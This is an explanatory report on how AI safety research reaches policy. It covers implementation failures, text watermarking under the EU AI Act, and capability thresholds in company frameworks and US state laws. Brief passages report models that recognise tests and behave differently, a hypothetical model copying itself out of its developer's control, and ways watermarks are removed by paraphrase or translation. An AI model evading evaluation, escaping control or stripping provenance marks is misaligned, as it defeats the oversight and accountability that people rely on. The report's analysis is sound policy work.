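# Gaps between AI safety research and policy, and coordination among safety teams

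## How safety research reaches policy, and where it can fail

Technical AI safety research develops methods to measure, prevent or contain harmful behaviour and misuse of AI systems. Researchers write tests for dangerous abilities, train models to refuse certain requests, and build monitors that catch a model misbehaving once people are using it. AI policy consists of laws, official standards, government programmes, and companies' public commitments about their own conduct.

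Safety research and policy depend on each other. A legal duty to test for a danger achieves little until somebody knows how to test for it, and even a good test is of little use if no company runs it. Implementation is the step between the two, where somebody applies a policy or a known method and somebody checks that they have. Safety research groups also have to divide the work among themselves, mostly without anyone in charge, so an important problem can be neglected while several teams work on a popular one.

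Several kinds of organisation take part. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and employ safety teams. A safety team is any group whose job is safety research or testing, whether it sits in a company, a government institute, a university or a non-profit. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices. Standards bodies bring engineers, companies and governments together to write technical specifications. Legislators pass laws and regulators enforce them.

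### From a finding to checked practice

One example is robustness, the ability of a system to keep working properly when its inputs change or someone attacks it. Researchers in a university or a company safety team find that small changes to an input make a model give wrong answers. That finding is of little use on its own, so a safety team, an institute or a non-profit has to turn it into a test that engineers who didn't invent it can run, with a list of changes to try and a way of scoring the result. A standards body decides which tests count and what score passes. A legislature makes robustness a legal duty, or a company publicly promises it. Engineers at the company run the test on the product and fix what fails, and a regulator or an outside evaluator checks their work.

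The EU passed its AI Act before the technical standards that support it were finished. The Act sets duties in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which a joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing. Following the standards is voluntary, but *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) explains that a company that does so gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators treat it as compliant with the matching part of the Act. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty in writing them to the state of the science, because a standard needs test methods that an auditor can reproduce and the field has few mature ones. The standards were still unfinished when *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) looked at how legal requirements reach development teams. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk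 AI Systems* (2026), the delay leaves part of the specification that companies must meet undefined.

Some older industries have standards that state how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation limit, under which a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Crossing such a threshold shows that harm has become possible, but not how likely it is or how many people it would hurt, so it is hard to judge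 how much protection is enough.

Some technical work serves the later steps directly. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) maps this field, which covers technical work meant to show where rules are needed, inform them, or make them workable and enforceable. For instance, researchers who track progress in video generation can warn legislators that the deepfake problem is about to get worse. Better models of how a harm would come about help legislators choose between regulatory instruments. A reliable way to test a model without seeing its internals would let outside auditors enforce a safety requirement on a company that keeps those internals secret. Reuel and colleagues distinguish this work from safety research because it doesn't make a model safer by itself, though they accept that the two overlap.

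A company can also commit itself before any legislature acts. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces the spread of these frameworks from Anthropic's September 2023 policy, developed with the evaluation organisation METR, to twelve companies by December 2025, and into binding rules in the EU, California and New York. The idea spread quickly, but it is much harder to say what the documents have changed inside the companies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examined the wording of one framework and concluded that it does not secure any mitigation practice. OpenAI may do more than the text requires, but outsiders have few ways of finding out. Bengio,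 Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found little evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world, partly because incident reporting and monitoring are so limited. They also found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

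The sequence is less orderly in practice. *Engaged AI Governance* cites fieldwork at three AI start-ups by Ruster and Davis, who saw principles and practice continually shaping each other. Research also depends on policy. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement by more than 100 contributors from companies, governments, universities and civil society, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask policymakers to make developers report more, because researchers need that evidence for their work. Still, it helps to know at which stage a problem arises, since different people have to fix it. Ziosi and colleagues sort the problems they identify by whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or everyone agrees but the application falls short, and they name who should act on each. For example, they class planning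 for foreseeable misuse as an application problem and assign it to developers' security teams, security experts from other sectors and independent researchers.

### Four failures

Lawmakers can require something that nobody yet knows how to do. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for "systemic risks", and a US executive order, since revoked, contained a similar requirement. In *Position Paper at ICML*, Soder and three co-authors compared such policies with the tools available at the time and found that no evaluation existed for a wide range of risk scenarios. Almost all developers now test for dangerous capabilities, but with very uneven rigour. Evaluation methods can also stop working, as some recent models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The Singapore Consensus cites the evaluator Apollo Research,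 which concluded that its own tests of one Claude model could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend.

Companies can also fail to adopt safety methods that already exist. Child safety is the clearest example in the Singapore Consensus. Bengio and colleagues call the science there comparatively mature. Developers can filter abuse material out of training data, and detection tools exist. They write that protection falls short mostly because these methods are not standardised or widely adopted. Incidents involving sexual abuse material and "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures, have greatly increased. Part of the increase comes from commercial providers that have not adopted effective safeguards. Another part comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Users can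 remove most safeguards from these models, so the research there is unfinished.

Cost explains much of the reluctance. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes safety as a good that everybody enjoys whether or not they paid for it, so each company has a reason to let others pay. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, likewise argues that a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large. Other dangerous industries close this gap between private cost and public benefit with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability.

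Some safety work is neglected, meaning that it receives much less effort than its importance and chance of success would justify. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that crisis response is one such area. Companies and researchers have put great effort into preventing disasters and very little into deciding who would call whom, and who would do what, if prevention failed. For example, there is no agreed response if a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, which would leave everyone unsure how serious the situation is. Mengesha relies on published policies and proposals, and neglect is hard to establish from these. Ziosi and colleagues warn that an area may have few listed problems simply because nobody has explored it well enough to list them.

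The last failure is duplication, where two groups unknowingly do the same work and the repetition adds no evidence. For example, two government institutes could each spend a year building nearly the same test for chemical weapons knowledge, keep it confidential, and never compare results. Ziosi and colleagues warn of duplicative work, and Mengesha warns of organisations writing their crisis plans in isolation, but neither names a specific case.

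Replication resembles accidental duplication but is valuable, because a group repeats a study on purpose to find out whether the result holds. AI safety needs a good deal of replication. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, and the results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they make. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, cites research questioning whether red-teaming is reproducible at all. If one team has an 80% chance of finding a given flaw, adding a second team with the same chance raises the odds that at least one finds it to 96%, provided the teams don't share the same blind spots. The two institutes could have had some of that benefit from their accidental overlap if they had compared results.

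### What the failures cost: a toy calculation

A rough model shows how the steps combine. The numbers are illustrative and describe no real safeguard. Let *e* be the share of cases in which a safeguard works when people apply it properly, *c* the share of the exposure it covers (the models, users or uses through which harm could come), and *a* the share of covered cases in which people do apply it properly. Call the risk that a perfect safeguard, perfectly applied everywhere, would remove the avoidable risk. The share of it that the real safeguard removes is then

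*R* = *e* × *c* × *a*.

| | Works (*e*) | Covers (*c*) | Applied correctly (*a*) | Avoidable risk removed (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 70% | 28% |
| Better method | 90% | 50% | 70% | 31.5% |
| Wider coverage | 80% | 80% | 70% | 44.8% |
| More careful application | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% |

The comparison between the second and third rows slightly overstates the advantage of coverage, because coverage rises by 30 points and the other factor by only 10. Even with equal rises, coverage helps most because it started lowest. Ten more points of coverage add 5.6 points to the result, compared with 4 for application and 3.5 for the method. The formula doesn't account for how hard each improvement is to achieve. Raising effectiveness by ten points might take one good research project, while raising coverage by ten points might take an act of parliament, and people who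 work on AI risk disagree about which is harder to get.

If a rule has no working method behind it, *e* stays near zero, and more coverage or diligence won't help. When few companies adopt a working method, *c* is small. When work on a danger is neglected, there is no safeguard against it and all of that risk remains. When two teams duplicate work, the second team raises none of the three figures, though it could have raised one by doing different work.

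Multiplying averages also assumes that the covered half of the exposure is as dangerous as the uncovered half. That is doubtful for voluntary measures, because careful companies may well be the first to sign up. In that case, covering 50% of the exposure addresses less than 50% of the risk.

The product *e* × *c* × *a* gives a larger error when one careless developer is enough to cause the harm. Blomquist and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economics of public goods. With aggregate-effort goods, everyone's contributions add up. With single-best-shot goods, one success is enough for everyone. For example, a breakthrough in proving mathematically that software meets its specification would serve every developer. With weakest-link goods, the worst performer sets the level of safety for all, as when a disease escapes from the one country that was not watching for it. The product suits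 harms that add up, such as fraud or abusive images, where protecting half the users spares roughly half the victims.

Suppose instead that ten developers each run an independent chance of causing the same catastrophe, and that a perfect safeguard reaches five of them. If each chance is 1%, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 4.9%, close to the halving given by the product. If each chance is 30%, the total risk falls only from 97% to 83%, because the five developers without the safeguard are still likely to cause the catastrophe.

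Deliberate misuse is worse still, because the attacker can choose which model to use. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so if nine of ten comparable models refuse, they can use the tenth. The product would show 90% coverage, even though the safeguard has barely inconvenienced a determined attacker. This is a practical concern because open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, according to the Singapore Consensus. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could also devastate the whole industry, including the careful companies, by destroying public trust, much as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, and that the odds of such an error rise with the number of developers. For harms of this kind, getting the last and least willing developer to adopt a safeguard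 can be worth more than any improvement to the one the others already use.

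## Watermarking AI content: rules written before a reliable method existed

A watermark in AI-generated text is a pattern in the choice of words that readers don't notice but a computer can detect. Newspapers, social media platforms and teachers could use it to check whether an AI system helped write something. The EU's 2024 AI Act made it a legal duty to mark AI-generated content, at a time when Google was only beginning to add a text watermark to a consumer product. The duty took effect in August 2026, so the method can now be compared with the law's requirements.

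### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and uses them to draw the next token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to leave a trace in those draws. A secret rule uses the previous token to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a share γ being green. The software then adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token before the model draws. Each new token produces a new split, so no word is always green.

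The bonus has more effect when several tokens are plausible. With δ = 2, it multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "big" and "large" each have a 50% chance and only "large" is green, the chance of "large" rises to 88%. After "Barack", however, the model may give "Obama" a 99.9% chance, and even if "Obama" is red, the model will still choose it more than 99% of the time. The watermark therefore changes predictable text very little, which protects accuracy but makes the watermark hard to detect in such text.

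The detector needs the text and the secret rule, but not the model. It recreates the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Somebody writing without knowledge of the rule would use about γT green tokens in a text of T tokens. If the text contains *g* green tokens, the detector computes

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give.

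In a 200-token text with γ = 0.5, a human writer would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the text has 130, then *z* = 30/7.07, or about 4.2, which roughly one human text in 100,000 would reach by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark when *z* is above 4, so this text counts as watermarked. If someone rewrites it and only 110 green tokens remain, *z* falls to 10/7.07, or about 1.4. About one human text in twelve scores that high, so the detector can no longer distinguish the text from human writing.

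The watermark is easier to detect in longer texts because *z* grows with the square root of the length. A text with 65% green tokens, like the original above, needs about 180 tokens to reach a score of 4. The rewritten version, with 55%, would need 1,600. The same amount of rewriting may therefore hide the watermark in an email but not in a long report.

Companies now favour a gentler method called SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, with a secret key deciding each match. In the setting that companies report using, the model chooses its words with the same probabilities as it would without the watermark,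 averaged over all possible keys. This protects quality but leaves a weaker signal than a bonus for green tokens. The detector averages scores derived from the key instead of counting green tokens.

### Signed metadata and image watermarks

Companies can also attach a label to a file. Under an industry standard called C2PA, the software that makes a picture adds a note about the picture's origin to the file's metadata, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later tampering. The note can carry much more detail than a watermark, and reading it involves no statistics. But social media platforms often strip metadata automatically when people share a picture (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*), and text copied out of a chat window has no file to carry a label.

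An image watermark is part of the picture itself, either as slight changes to the pixels or as a pattern in the random noise from which some models build an image, so it can survive the loss of the metadata. A picture can also hold a far larger hidden signal than a paragraph, because it may contain millions of pixels, while a paragraph has only a few hundred words. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using both C2PA labels and SynthID watermarks for images, and since July 2026 OpenAI has also added SynthID watermarks to supported audio.

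### From voluntary promises to legal duties

In July 2023, several leading AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways, such as watermarking, to tell users when content is AI-generated. An executive order that October, since revoked, called for standards for labelling and detecting such content. Neither the promise nor the order required companies to mark AI-generated content.

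Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer generative AI systems, to give their output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. Deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must visibly disclose deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that the marking duty applies to finished systems such as apps, not to the models inside them, and that free and open-source systems are not exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

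The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. Practical guidance came only in June 2026, less than two months before the duty applied, in a voluntary code of practice (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). This code is separate from the EU's code for general-purpose models, which deals with the safety of the models themselves. The marking code accepts watermarking as one method and commits signatories to provide detection systems. About 190 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have a practical reason to sign, because the Commission states in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

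The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, it delayed the marking duty only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, and by four months. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that companies needn't mark content already in circulation before August. California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day as the EU duty, according to CREATe, a university research centre that describes the two laws as very similar.

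| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| EU: providers mark output of new systems | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: providers mark output of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU: deployers disclose deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| California: AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 |

### What the tests find

Text watermarks can work very well in favourable conditions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of 200 tokens each with a watermark strength of δ = 2, and their detector caught 98.4% of them at a threshold that should wrongly flag only 3 human texts in 100,000. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

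Results for the gentler method are much weaker. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They allowed the detector to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, over 300 times the rate in the earlier experiment, but it still caught only 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a stronger nudge and an older model continuing news-like text. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector, and SynthID-Text's trained detector might do better.

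Computer code is harder still to watermark, because the programming language dictates many of the tokens. Nemecek and colleagues gave the models 364 programming problems and measured how often a watermarked answer would score higher than an unwatermarked one. It would do so 55% of the time on one model and 57% on the other, compared with 50% by chance. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The share of correct programs fell by three percentage points on Llama and didn't measurably fall on Gemma, although users had complained that watermarks would spoil their code. In prose, the watermark changed quality no more than a different random seed did.

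False positives matter a great deal when most of the texts are human-written. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which a watermarked model wrote 1,000. With the 200-token figures above, the detector would catch 390 of those and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so almost one accusation in five would be false. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false accusations but miss more AI-written essays. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the *z* test gives more false positives in practice than the theory predicts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues identify repetition as one cause. If a phrase that happens to be green occurs twenty times in a human text, a detector that doesn't skip repeats counts the same coincidence twenty times.

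A correct detection may also mislead. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic explains that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A student who wrote an essay and asked Claude for extensive corrections could look the same as one who had Claude write the whole essay.

Watermarks generally survive light editing, but thorough paraphrasing weakens them substantially, and Nemecek and colleagues report that they don't survive translation. They also cite a theoretical result that anyone who can rewrite a text and judge the quality of each version can eventually remove any watermark that preserves quality. The result depends on assumptions about the attacker and doesn't mean that removal is easy for everyone. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as removing Claude's watermark had more than 10,000 stars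 on GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 popular image generators and found machine-readable marks in 19 of them (38%). Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks, with one using both. Marking was most common among companies that built their own model and offered it to the public, with eight out of ten marking their images. Marks often disappeared when another company put the same model into its own app. Nine generators added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, often by paying, so only four (8%) would always label deepfakes.

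It's also hard for outsiders to check whether a company has added the watermark it promised. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes an attempt to do this with Claude. A published test that works without the secret key found nothing in ten configurations of a model that Anthropic lists as watermarked. A redesigned test did find a pattern, and one older Claude model began to show a similar pattern after Anthropic added it to the list. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation, but the formal result was inconclusive because the model had refused some prompts more often than others, which could have distorted the pattern. Confirming that the text carries the mark would require Anthropic's own detector, which Desyatirikov couldn't access.

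### Policy ahead of its tools

Reuel, Soder and colleagues had warned of this kind of problem two years earlier, in *Position* (2024). They compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of research and concluded that many rules rely on technical solutions that may not exist yet. They were fairly positive about watermarks, noting significant advances, but were more concerned about AI content without a watermark, which is hard to detect in any medium. The EU duty leaves much of that problem unsolved, since a detector for Claude's watermark can't recognise text from another company's model.

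They found similar gaps elsewhere. The AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but regulators had no way to verify whether someone was training a large model. The Act also expects developers of high-risk systems to reduce bias in their data, although researchers don't agree on how to define or measure fairness.

Reuel and colleagues therefore called for more technical AI governance, the work of building tools that make rules workable. They gave examples for data, computing, models and outputs. They wanted ways to find copyrighted or harmful material in training sets, and to tell from a chip's activity whether it is training a model or running one. They also wanted more reliable tests of models, secure access for outside auditors, and robust tools to trace where AI-generated content came from. They promised a full research agenda. *Open Problems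 in Technical AI Governance*, which came out later in 2024, covers the field much more thoroughly.

Tools aren't enough if nobody in government understands them. Reuel and colleagues cite figures from 2017 in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US went into government and over 65% went into industry. They give the Boeing 737 crashes as a warning, because engineers at the US aviation regulator hadn't fully grasped the risks of the flight-control software, which escaped closer scrutiny.

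### Whether the duty produced the method

One reply is that legislators shouldn't wait for a finished method, because companies have little reason to develop one until a law requires it. Some of the best evidence for this comes from OpenAI, which had built a text watermark by 2024 but chose not to release it. Nemecek and colleagues report that the company worried about easy removal, the number of people who would be wrongly accused even at a low error rate, and the burden on non-native speakers, who rely more on AI writing tools. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its marking work to text in the EU, citing compliance with the AI Act. Anthropic gives the same reason for marking Claude's text. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region, so the European law also affects text that people generate elsewhere.

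However, the law mostly spread a method that already existed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the approach behind Claude's watermark in 2022, and Google was using SynthID-Text in Gemini two years before the duty applied. In terms of the previous section's toy calculation, the duty has raised coverage, but there is little sign yet that it has raised effectiveness. Further demand might well improve detection on short texts, but if the theoretical result is right, it is unlikely to produce a watermark that nobody can remove.

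In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) accept that limit and propose a more modest kind of compliance. A company would obtain a certificate before releasing its system, its detector would issue signed reports, and the company would recalibrate the detector as conditions changed. This would fit the wording of Article 50, which requires only what is technically feasible. Without such a standard, a company could argue that a watermark that goes undetected in most short texts is the best available, and would have little legal reason to improve it.

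The value of a weak but widespread watermark depends on its purpose. It could help a platform label the large amount of AI content that people post without trying to hide its origin. It will do much less against someone determined to deceive, who can rewrite the text or use a model that doesn't watermark its output.

Some of what is missing requires no scientific advance. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matching outputs with and without the watermark, disclose the settings they use, and provide a detector that gives a score, not just a verdict. Companies could do all of this now, and to produce the matching outputs they would only need to switch the watermark off for some samples. The other requests, such as accredited auditors and a shared test protocol, need new institutions. The code of practice commits its signatories to detection systems but doesn't specify any of these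 measures.

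## Capability thresholds: from a research proposal to company policy and law

Rules on dangerous capabilities began as a research proposal, whereas the EU required companies to mark AI content before anyone had a reliable way to mark text. In 2023, evaluators proposed that developers test their models for specific dangers and commit to safeguards in advance. Companies adopted the idea voluntarily, and lawmakers followed. Much of the proposal survived, but the American state laws left out its most demanding part, a commitment to stop when safeguards are inadequate.

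### The evaluators' proposal

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described what such a commitment should contain. METR, then called ARC Evals, wanted each developer to name the test results that would mean it was unsafe to continue, and the safeguards it was relying on until then. The developer would also need tests that would catch dangers early, and a plan to pause if it couldn't improve its safeguards quickly. Outsiders should be able to check whether it was keeping its commitments.

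METR hoped to win over people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who expected a catastrophe and someone who thought the worry was premature could both accept a rule that halted development only when tests found a dangerous ability. The rule works only if the tests are accurate, and METR admitted that they might not be. The science was very new, and a test sensitive enough to catch every early warning might also give constant false alarms.

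The policies were meant to prepare the way for regulation. Companies would try out tests and safeguards, outsiders would criticise them, and regulators would later have working practices to draw on and experienced people to hire. METR didn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough. When readers worried that the proposal might look like a substitute for regulation, METR revised it to rule out that reading.

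METR also recognized that the world could end up worse off if careful companies paused while careless ones raced ahead. It suggested an exception that would let a developer continue if it considered the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

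### From one company's policy to state law

When Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, it credited METR with originating the approach. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's models improved faster than its safeguards, the company would have to pause training. Only the board could change the policy, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic hadn't yet defined the fourth level, but promised to specify the safeguards for it before any model reached the third.

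At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish their own thresholds before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counted only twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025, so by that count at least four signatories were about ten months late.

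The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models followed in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign must show this another way. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains, signatories must write a safety framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework divides each risk into tiers according to what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and developers must estimate when their models will reach it, which gives the authorities time to prepare.

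In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

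New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The federal FRONTIER Act's limits on state regulation target the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

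### How the biological weapons threshold changed

METR used biological weapons to show how a threshold would work. Someone with enough expertise can probably already build one, so the concern is a model that makes the expertise widely available, for example by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The developer of such a model would have to stop everyone, including its own staff, from getting this help, and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). A developer that failed to block the help couldn't use the model even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security improved.

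Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model reached the third safety level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks. Anthropic could release a model at that level only if world-class red-teamers found no meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This condition was stricter than a promise to carry out red-teaming, because a bad result would block the release.

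Applying the threshold still requires measuring how much a model helps. Anthropic described one attempt in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. The experiment tested only written plans, and even a good one may fail in a laboratory.

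Other developers and researchers rely on cheaper tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for Chinese developers in July 2025. One of its "red lines" is that a model must not make it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. The framework recommends checking this with WMDP-Bio, which consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. Any laboratory can repeat these tests, but a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

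The legal definitions depend on the size of the possible disaster. SB 53 covers expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, uses almost the same figures and covers help that isn't otherwise publicly available.

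| | What counts as dangerous help | Who tests | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal (2023) | Guidance that replaces expertise | Developer, open to outside criticism | Developer | No use until misuse is blocked; no further such models until weights are secure |
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | Substantially more risk than from search engines or textbooks | Anthropic, with expert red-teamers | Anthropic | Stronger security; no release if red-teamers find meaningful risk |
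| EU code (2025) | A risk tier that the developer defines | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer, under the EU AI Office's supervision | No release unless the developer judges the risk acceptable |
| SB 53 (2025) | Expert-level help that could contribute to a disaster of the stated size | Developer | Developer | Whatever the developer's own framework provides |
| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Help not publicly available, with a similar scale of harm | Developer; also a licensed verifier for the largest companies | Developer; the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | The framework's safeguards; possibly a temporary federal order |

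The comparison with what people can find without AI carried over from Anthropic's policy into the American definitions, so developers do not have to block information that is in any library. Written thresholds and testing also carried over, and the state laws added a duty to report incidents.

The laws tie particular dangers to particular safeguards much more loosely than METR did. California requires developers to describe their thresholds and precautions but doesn't specify how good the precautions must be. The figure of 50 deaths or injuries doesn't help much, because it describes the size of a disaster and doesn't correspond to any test score. An engineer who learns that a model raises planning scores from 25% to 63% can't tell from the statute whether that increase is too large.

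The duty to stop also changed. The EU code keeps a version of it, since signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. SB 53 has no such rule. The FRONTIER Act would restore some of it by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. METR wanted safeguards in place before a model with dangerous abilities was used, whereas the Secretary would need evidence that a catastrophe was a present or impending risk.

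The bill also treats benefits differently than METR did. For the largest developers, outside verifiers would judge whether safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. METR expected models with biological weapons capabilities to have valuable medical uses too, but would have let a developer offer those uses only if it could prevent the harmful ones. Under the bill's test, a sufficiently useful model might pass with weaker safeguards.

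### What two companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to rely on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

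The change had precedents. METR had proposed an exception for this situation in 2023, and Mengesha points out that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without them. Mengesha thinks this relaxes the commitment without reducing the danger. METR's exception was much narrower, because it required the developer to exhaust the alternatives and be open with its employees, its board and the government about the danger.

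The argument for the rewrite is serious. If Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, the most capable models would come from companies that had made no such promise, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry handled them. But companies in a close race rarely have a significant lead, so the pledge to pause stops applying when competition is strongest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners. An unconditional pledge from one company may be unrealistic, but if so, voluntary policies can't do what METR hoped unless a rule also binds competitors.

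OpenAI has acted on the two capability thresholds in its framework, High and Critical. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The 2025 version defines Critical for cyberattacks roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber in February 2026, as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level for its next model and had paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026).

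In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber abilities.

The finding led OpenAI to pause work and restrict access. It didn't prevent a release, and the framework was designed to allow one with adequate safeguards. But OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough, so the public has to trust the company on the most important point.

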